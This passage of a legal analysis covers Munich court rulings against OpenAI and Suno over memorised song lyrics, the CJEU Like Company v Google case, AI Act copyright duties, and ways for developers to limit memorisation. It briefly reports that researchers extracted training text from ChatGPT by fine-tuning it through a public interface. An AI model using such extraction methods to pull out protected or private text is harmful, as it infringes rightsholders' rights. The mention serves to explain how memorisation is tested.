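Suno invoked fair use. It argued that two US decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, had found AI training highly transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. The Munich judges relied on the US Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, under which a new purpose is a matter of degree and courts must weigh it against the commercial nature of the use. They concluded that fair use did not cover Suno's copying because its generator had produced outputs substantially similar to the originals (paragraph 428). They researched US law themselves and refused Suno's request for an expert.

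The court reached different results for similar copies. Under Article 4, a corpus copy made for analysis remains lawful even if the model later memorises the work, but under its reading of fair use, the court counted the similar outputs against the earlier copying. If Suno had built its corpus in Germany from lawfully accessible recordings without valid opt-outs, the court's reading of section 44b would have permitted those copies.

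US courts do not have to follow a German court's view of fair use. The Munich judges also noted that a state can enforce judgments only on its own territory or, with consent, on another state's. GEMA may therefore find the ban on training in the US much harder to enforce than the orders concerning Germany.

### The orders against Suno

The court prohibited Suno from copying the six works in the US to train a music model and from storing them in a model's parameters in Germany. It also prohibited Suno from communicating the works to the German public through its generator, and from copying or communicating altered versions like those in the outputs GEMA had submitted. Suno can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach.

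Suno must also disclose the extent of its infringements and its revenue from them, and is liable for damages in an amount still to be determined. These two orders cover only "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and the "Mambo No. 5" chorus. GEMA had no agreement with one of the three composers of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". For those songs it asked only for an injunction, which German law allows each co-author to seek separately.

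GEMA lost one claim that it had won against OpenAI, that the service made the works available to the public. The court found that GEMA had not proved that users could call up a song whenever they chose, because obtaining one had taken up to 176 identical prompts (paragraph 316). GEMA said that other outputs also infringed copyright, but it had not submitted them for these six songs. The court instead relied on a broader right of communication to the public, which does not require such reliable access. It reasoned that with more than two million visitors in one month, enough people could reach the works even if only one attempt in 176 succeeded.

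The judgment was not final when the court delivered it. GEMA may provisionally enforce each of the four prohibitions if it provides security of €150,000 for that prohibition. The court also allowed GEMA to publish the orders in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at Suno's expense once the judgment becomes final. An appeal by Suno would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which is also responsible for OpenAI's appeal.

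### OpenAI's appeal and the refused reference

OpenAI's appeal is pending under file number 6 U 3662/25 e. If the appeal judges agree that the models contain copies of the lyrics, they can confirm the regional court's reading of Article 4, reject it, or refer the question to the Court of Justice. A further appeal would go to the Federal Court of Justice.

The regional court could have referred the question to the Court of Justice, but it did not have to. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges only courts whose decisions cannot be appealed to refer questions of EU law, and even they need not do so if the correct answer is beyond reasonable doubt. The regional court declined to make a reference because it considered the copies in the models clearly outside Article 4 (OpenAI judgment, paragraphs 309 to 312).

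The refusal was lawful and avoided a long delay. The Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI and copyright, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), on 3 April 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the Advocate General delivered his opinion 19 months later, on 3 November 2026. At the same pace, a reference from Munich in November 2025 would not have produced an opinion before June 2027.

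But the OpenAI case would have given the Court of Justice unusually suitable facts. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data, GEMA's lawyers had switched off the agents' online search, and the regional court had found that the models retained protected text. The Court of Justice could have been asked directly whether Article 4 covers such a copy. The Hungarian case raises that question much less clearly.

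### *Like Company v Google*

Like Company is a Hungarian publisher whose websites include balatonkornyeke.hu, a news site financed by advertising. According to heise online's *Text generation*, the company alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced an article about a planned dolphin aquarium. It relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 Directive, which gives publishers control over certain online uses of their publications. This right is separate from the journalists' copyright in their articles.

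The Hungarian court referred four questions. The first is whether Gemini's answers communicate the publisher's content to the public. The second, as William Fry summarises it, is whether training through tokenisation and the learning of linguistic patterns is a reproduction. The third is whether Article 4 covers such training if it is a reproduction. The fourth is whether the chatbot's provider is responsible for reproducing protected content in response to a user's prompt.

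An answer to the third question would matter for song lyrics even though the case concerns press publications. Article 4 creates one exception to several rights, including the author's reproduction right and the press publishers' right, and its wording does not give "for the purposes of text and data mining" a different meaning for each right.

The European Copyright Society doubted that the case was suitable for settling such questions. In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, it criticised the Hungarian court for confusing chatbots, language models and search engines, and for mixing questions about training with those about the chatbot's answers. It also pointed out that a chatbot can retrieve a web page to answer a user's question, and that this data is generally not used in training. The society wanted the Court of Justice, if it accepted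 the reference, to consider the first and fourth questions together and focus on what the chatbot displays.

This criticism concerns the main difference from the Munich case. If a chatbot finds the dolphin article online and summarises it, it need not have memorised anything, so the similarity between its answer and the article is weak evidence of what its parameters contain.

### The hearing in Luxembourg

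The Court of Justice's Grand Chamber, which hears especially important cases, held the hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, a law firm that represents Google. The Munich court had heard the Suno case the day before.

The publisher, Like Company, argued that Google had used its material for training beyond what the mining exception allows and had then communicated it to a new public. According to the think tank CEPA, Google replied that the chatbot's answer had reproduced only some central facts from the article. If that is right, Google might win the claim about the answer without the judges examining training.

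Advocate General Szpunar also considered how to determine where the damage occurred, an issue that bears on the Suno ruling too. Google had argued that Hungarian law could apply to the chatbot's answers in Hungary but not to training elsewhere. Szpunar suggested that the court might have to look at the entire chain of actions leading to an infringement. He compared the process to copying a book without permission in one country and distributing it in another.

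Guadamuz (2026) criticised this suggestion in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*. He argued that the comparison fails because training produces a model, not a book that someone can carry across a border. He also warned that courts might treat any later use of a model as an extension of its training, even if the output reproduces no protected expression.

His argument for examining each act separately fits the Munich court's method. In the Suno case, the judges applied US law to the training copies and German law to the models stored in Germany and the outputs. But the Munich judges rejected his view that models contain no copies as such. Separating the acts did not protect Suno, because GEMA could bring the US and German claims in the same court.

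### What the Advocate General's opinion leaves open

Szpunar delivered his opinion in November, though observers had expected it in September. According to Digital Policy Alert, the opinion's main finding is that AI chatbots' real-time reuse of press publications may infringe publishers' rights. That finding concerns material a chatbot retrieves when it answers, whereas GEMA's evidence against OpenAI concerned text the models had retained from training.

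If the judges follow Szpunar's advice and reject the questions on training as inadmissible, their ruling will not decide whether Article 4 covers a memorised work. His provisional view that the exception usually covers copying for training matches the Munich court's starting point.

His condition of lawful access gives Suno little certainty. It rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. YouTube is a lawful source, but the Munich court objected to how Suno had taken the recordings from it.

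### Answers that would confirm or defeat the Munich reading

The Court of Justice could still answer the questions on training.

| Answer from the Court of Justice | Effect on the Munich reading of Article 4 |
|---|---|
| The questions on training are inadmissible | It remains open to challenge in the German courts |
| Neither training nor the finished model involves a reproduction | It becomes irrelevant, because there is no copy to excuse |
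| Article 4 covers copies that serve the analysis, but not works retained in the model | Confirmed |
| Article 4 covers every copy resulting from training, including those in the model | Defeated |
| Article 4 does not apply to generative AI training | GEMA's result stands, but the court was wrong about the corpus |

If the Court of Justice ruled only that Article 4 covers training, that would not defeat the Munich reading. The Munich court accepts that and could continue to treat memorised works as a separate matter. OpenAI needs the Court of Justice to rule that the exception also covers protected text in the finished model. Even then, OpenAI would have to show that it had lawful access to the works and that there was no valid opt-out.

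The same applies to a general statement that training is not reproduction. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, the Google-funded article, supports this answer by arguing that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. But the Munich court found that OpenAI's models had retained expression as well as patterns. Only an answer that also dealt with memorised works would clearly overturn that finding.

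The fourth question could affect the rest of both Munich rulings. If the Court of Justice attributed a chatbot's answers to the user rather than the provider, OpenAI and Suno would have a new argument against liability for copies in their outputs. That argument would not involve Article 4 or the copies in the models, which would remain a separate issue.

In July 2025, Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) forecast that the ruling would not come before 2027.

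## What developers training in Europe can and cannot rely on

On the Munich court's reading, a developer can use the mining exception to build and analyse a training corpus, but needs permission for any protected text that stays in the model. The OpenAI judgment binds only the parties, and the appeal court may overturn it. Other developers still have good reason to plan for the court's reading, because the same chamber repeated it in the Suno case and GEMA can bring further claims in Munich.

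### Which acts the exception covers

| Act | Does the exception cover it? | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading works for a corpus | Yes | Lawful access, no valid opt-out, and deletion once mining no longer requires the copies |
| Converting works into tokens or other formats | Yes | The same |
| Running the training program | Analysis needs no exception, and the exception probably covers short-lived copies in working memory | The same, for those copies |
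| Keeping a recognisable protected text in the parameters | No | A licence |
| Hosting a model that contains such a text | No | A licence |
| Hosting a model that contains none | There is no copy to excuse | Nothing further |
| Showing a protected text in an answer | No | A licence or a different exception |

The duty to delete makes it difficult to check a model for memorisation, because the developer needs the original texts for comparison even after training has ended. The developer could argue that the check is mining too, though no court has decided this point. The Hamburg appeal court regarded comparing a picture with its description as a complete analysis, and comparing a lyric with a model's answers also produces information about a correlation.

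A German software firm that trains nothing itself still makes another copy of whatever a model has memorised when it downloads the model and runs it on its own server. LG München I held the OpenAI companies responsible for the copies in the models because they provide the models (paragraph 220), and German law allows an injunction even against someone who is not at fault. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that hosts someone else's model, though neither Munich case involved one.

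A chatbot can also look up a lyric on the web instead of producing it from its parameters. That avoids the copy in the model, but the answer may still infringe copyright. The Advocate General's opinion in the Google case suggests as much for news articles.

### The orders against OpenAI

The order prohibits OpenAI from keeping copies of the lyrics in its models and from reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. If OpenAI disobeys, a court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach or detention of up to six months. These penalties do not apply to the infringements that led to the order.

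LG München I declared both companies liable for damages for past infringements but did not set an amount. They must first give GEMA an itemised account of how extensively they used the lyrics and what revenue they earned from them. Each company's account starts from the date it began offering ChatGPT in Germany.

German law lets a rightsholder calculate damages from its own loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee. Profit would be hard to establish here because hardly anyone subscribes to a general chatbot just to read song lyrics. A licence fee for nine lyrics is easier to estimate and would probably be small compared with the cost of replacing a model.

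OpenAI must also pay 80% of the costs of the proceedings and €4,620.70, plus interest, towards GEMA's legal costs from before the lawsuit. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the orders in a quarter-page notice in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at OpenAI's expense.

GEMA can enforce the orders during the appeal if it provides security, which would compensate OpenAI if the appeal succeeded. The court set the security at €200,000 for each prohibition and €40,000 for the disclosure. OpenAI wanted a much higher sum based on its German revenue, arguing that it would have to shut down its models for about 18 months until the appeal hearing. The judges replied that OpenAI itself had said training a new model takes six months, and that it had supported its estimate of lost profit with little more than a flat percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions (paragraphs 314 and 315).

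Withdrawing a model is not enough to avoid an injunction. OpenAI had removed model 4 from the German service more than six months before the ruling. But after an infringement, German courts presume that the infringer may repeat it, and the infringer can rebut this only with a binding promise to stop, backed by a penalty. OpenAI had not given one (paragraph 221).

### Negligence and the refusal of a grace period

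Being at fault made OpenAI liable for damages and ruled out a defence under section 100 of the German Copyright Act. That section lets an infringer who acted neither deliberately nor negligently pay compensation instead of stopping, if stopping would cause it disproportionate harm.

The court found OpenAI at least negligent because it had known since 2021 that its models could memorise training data. A study from that year revealed this risk in GPT-2, although it did not show that a later model would contain "Atemlos". German law requires anyone who uses protected works to check carefully that they are entitled to do so.

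OpenAI argued that it had made an excusable mistake about the law. The judges accept such a mistake only from someone who had no reason to expect the courts to decide differently (paragraph 233). This standard is strict, because open disagreement among lawyers makes a mistake harder to excuse. OpenAI did not even claim to have taken legal advice, but a favourable legal opinion would probably not protect a developer that knows about the Munich rulings.

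OpenAI also asked for at least six months to adapt before the injunction took effect. The court refused because the companies had known about the infringements at least since GEMA's warning letter of 6 November 2024. That gave them more than a year, about twice the time they said they needed to train a new model (paragraph 229).

This reasoning assumes that the new model would not memorise the same lyrics. The assumption is plausible for nine known songs, since OpenAI could search its corpus for the lyrics and remove them. It would be much less plausible for an order covering GEMA's whole repertoire, because a developer could not easily find every quotation of every song.

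The court left open whether a copyright injunction can ever be disproportionate (paragraph 227). German patent law expressly allows for that possibility, but the Copyright Act does so only when a rightsholder demands the destruction, recall or surrender of infringing copies. Even if the proportionality principle applied, the judges saw no special hardship for OpenAI.

### Training abroad and hosting in Germany

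Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, a court applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. LG München I therefore applied German law to both OpenAI's US company and its Irish one (paragraph 157). It did not examine where OpenAI had trained its models.

In the Suno case, LG München I (2026) recorded that the servers in Germany belonged to an outside company. GEMA argued that Suno was responsible even if it had not chosen the region itself, because it had accepted that the model would end up on German servers. A developer that lets a cloud provider choose the server location can face the same argument.

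Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes the judgment as the first in Europe to hold that training done entirely outside the EU can still lead to German copyright liability. That description could mislead, because the judges assessed the training copies under US law, as SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) notes, and applied German law only to what happened in Germany.

Under the territorial rule, the result depends on where the model is trained and where it is hosted. The table covers cases where the model has memorised protected lyrics and people in Germany use the chatbot.

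| Training | Hosting | Does German law apply to the copies in the model? | Does it apply to lyrics shown to users in Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | Yes | Yes |
| US | Germany | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | US | Yes, to the copies that training creates in Germany | Yes |
| US | US | No | Yes |

Moving both training and hosting abroad would therefore remove the German claim about the model but not the claim about the chatbot's answers. Moving them to another EU country would change less, because courts there apply the same directive and may read Article 4 the same way, although the Munich ruling does not bind them.

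EU law might eventually protect works against training outside the EU, a question Szpunar considered separately. He suggested that courts might look at the entire chain of actions leading to an infringement, which could connect foreign training with its effects in Europe. However, he discussed training in a part of the opinion headed "hypothetical".

### Keeping texts out of the parameters

Developers can most safely deal with memorisation before and during training. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), a law firm's note, advises developers to remove duplicates, use regularisation and targeted anti-memorisation techniques, and filter prompts and outputs, particularly for short works such as lyrics and poems. A model can memorise a whole chorus because it is so short, and even a few lines make up a large part of the song.

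Removing duplicates from training data addresses the suspected main cause of memorisation. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that their models produced memorised text about ten times less often after deduplication. One of their methods looked for identical passages of at least 50 tokens, a threshold that could miss the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" when websites quote it in otherwise different texts. An exact search also misses copies of the lyric that fans have typed with different spelling or punctuation.

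For known songs, a developer can instead search the corpus for the lyrics and remove every copy found. This is more reliable but requires a collection of the texts, including those of less famous songs. OpenAI told the court that it already took many measures against output resembling its training data, but the nine lyrics still appeared in the chatbot's answers.

Regularisation methods discourage a model from fitting individual examples too closely. Some more targeted techniques leave certain tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the parameters, so the model is never trained on every token of a passage. Such techniques may prevent exact copies without preventing infringement, because the court asks whether original parts of the lyric remain recognisable. A version of "Über den Wolken" with a few changed words could therefore still infringe.

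Testing needs to follow the same legal standard. A developer that used the researchers' 50-token threshold as a copyright test would probably have cleared the short passages from "Männer" and "36 Grad", but OpenAI lost on both songs. A person therefore needs to compare short matches with the original.

A model that passes a memorisation test may still have memorised the text. Cooper points out that models trained to behave like chatbots tend not to reveal training data in standard tests, but that fine-tuning (further training) can make them reveal it. In 2024 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr reported extracting pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning it through OpenAI's public interface. Testing with plain questions shows what ordinary users are likely to obtain, which is only a minimum estimate of what the model contains.

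### Filters and unlearning

An output filter compares a chatbot's draft answer with protected texts and blocks matches. If it works, users do not receive the lyric, and the developer avoids claims based on the chatbot's answers. But the lyric remains in the model's parameters. GEMA made this objection in the Suno case, arguing that Suno's safeguards dealt only with regurgitation (paragraph 37 of that judgment). It also said that Suno had not yet introduced them when the lawsuit began.

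Utsunomiya and colleagues similarly argue that the parameters are stable files, and that a filter that hides a text from ordinary users leaves those files unchanged. They rely on the US definition of a copy, but like the German one, it requires the work to be fixed and perceptible, if necessary with a machine.

The Munich judges took the same view, but only in a remark that did not decide the case, so a developer could still dispute it on appeal. A working filter would also have prevented GEMA from proving memorisation as it did, by asking simple questions.

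Unlearning is meant to remove the text itself from the model. Some methods adjust the trained model's parameters to make a passage less likely, and others divide the training data in advance so that the developer has to retrain only part of the system. OpenAI and Frosio disagree about how well this works. Even a method that appears to succeed may only make the lyric harder to retrieve.

Utsunomiya and colleagues hold that the developer remains liable for the original copying even if unlearning makes the model's output statistically identical to that of a model retrained without the text.

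For damages, the Munich court's approach leads to the same result, because removing a lyric does not compensate anyone for its past use. But if the text has really gone, the model no longer breaches an injunction, and the developer has achieved what GEMA could otherwise make it do by retraining. The developer would have to show this with tests that go beyond ordinary questions.

### Licences

Only a licence makes a memorised copy lawful while it remains in the model. LG München I noted that OpenAI could avoid the injunction by taking one (paragraph 228). GEMA's agreements with the lyricists would allow it to license both training and output. A developer that bought only a training licence would still need permission to show lyrics to users.

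OpenAI accused GEMA of suing to force an unreasonable licensing model on it. Under that model, which GEMA presented in September 2024, providers of generative AI for music would pay 30% of their net income. GEMA replied that the model applied to songs, not to the lyrics in the case, and the court found that GEMA had not offered OpenAI any particular licensing model (paragraph 224). A similar share would be hard to justify for a chatbot that mostly writes emails and answers questions unrelated to music. As OpenAI pointed out, a German collecting society must grant licences on reasonable terms, so GEMA can dispute the price but has little room to refuse a licence.

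Part of the structure for wider licences already exists. The Suno judgment describes International Copyright Enterprise, which licenses the online repertoires of GEMA and its British and Swedish counterparts to digital music services across Europe. But these services play or sell songs, and a licence for online use does not necessarily cover AI training. A developer should also check that the licensor has obtained AI rights from every rightsholder, since GEMA had no agreement with one of the composers in the Suno case.

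A deal with one rightsholder also gives no protection against others. Warner Music and Suno announced a licensing partnership in November 2025, two weeks after the OpenAI ruling, but GEMA still won most of its case against Suno the following July. De Bandt expects the OpenAI ruling to put more pressure on developers to obtain licences. They can license a catalogue of songs, but hardly every text on the web, so most will have to combine licences with measures against memorisation.

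### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, both of which Suno cited in its defence.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI introduced model 5. Providers of models already on the market, such as 4o, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

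Developers cannot avoid these duties by training abroad. Recital 106 states that anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have the copyright policy, wherever the training took place. Copyright law itself is territorial, though, and the recital does not extend EU copyright law to copies made in the US, so a rightsholder who wants damages for such a copy still has to rely on American law.

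Providers use the Commission's template for the training summary to list the most important internet domains from which they collected content. If the list includes a lyrics website, GEMA knows where to start looking. But the summary does not identify individual songs, so it would not have replaced OpenAI's admission that the nine lyrics were in its training data.

The copyright chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice turns the policy duty into more specific commitments. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt and not to bypass technical barriers such as paywalls when they crawl the web. They also promise to exclude websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers, and to set up a contact point for complaints. A fan page with unlicensed lyrics would not normally be among these websites, so excluding them would not have kept "Atemlos" out of a corpus.

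The code requires signatories to have appropriate and proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. It does not expressly require them to keep protected texts out of a model's parameters. A signatory that filters outputs well could therefore comply with this part of the code and still infringe copyright, under the Munich court's reading, if its model's parameters contain protected texts.

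Complying with the AI Act is no defence to copyright infringement, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes, but it can provide useful evidence. A developer that records its sources and the opt-outs it found can more easily show that the mining exception covers its corpus.

### A test of 1,000 lyrics

Suppose a developer in Cologne trains a model on 100,000 lyrics and hosts it in Frankfurt. The developer has lawful access to all the lyrics, and no valid opt-out applies. Before release, it picks 1,000 of them at random and asks the model for each one by title, with web search switched off. The model reproduces 12 of them recognisably.

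Under the Munich court's reading, the mining exception covers the copies of all 12 lyrics in the training corpus but not the copies in the model. The test results suggest that the problem extends beyond those 12. If the sample's 1.2% rate is typical, the model would return about 1,200 of the 100,000 lyrics, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 700 to 2,100.

The test may also have missed some memorised lyrics. If a plain question reveals a memorised lyric only 60% of the time, 12 successes suggest that the model has memorised about 20 lyrics in the sample. Asking for each lyric five times would find about 99% of them if the attempts were independent, but would miss any that the model always refuses to reproduce.

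The remaining 988 lyrics may therefore be in the model. If they are not, the exception still covers their copies in the corpus under the narrower reading of paragraph 209, but under the broader reading the training on all 100,000 lyrics loses its protection.

| Response to the 12 lyrics | Effect on the copies in the model | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | They remain | Stops the lyrics as far as the filter works |
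| Hosting the model in the US | They remain, and German law still applies to the copies created in Cologne | German law still applies to users in Germany |
| Unlearning | Removes them only if the text can no longer be recovered | Stops the lyrics if it succeeds |
| Retraining without the 12 | Removes them if no other copies were in the corpus | Stops the lyrics |
| Licence | Makes them lawful for the future | Makes the answers lawful if the licence covers output |

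Removing only these 12 songs and retraining would take several months and might leave more than a thousand other memorised lyrics in the model. The developer would do better to search the entire corpus for repeated lyrics first, then retrain once and test a new random sample. It could license the songs that users are most likely to request.

Testing before release limits the damage because no user has yet received a lyric, but it also gives the developer knowledge that a court can use against it. OpenAI argued that a model's operator does not know in advance what the model will generate. The developer in Cologne could not make that argument about these 12 songs if it released the model unchanged.
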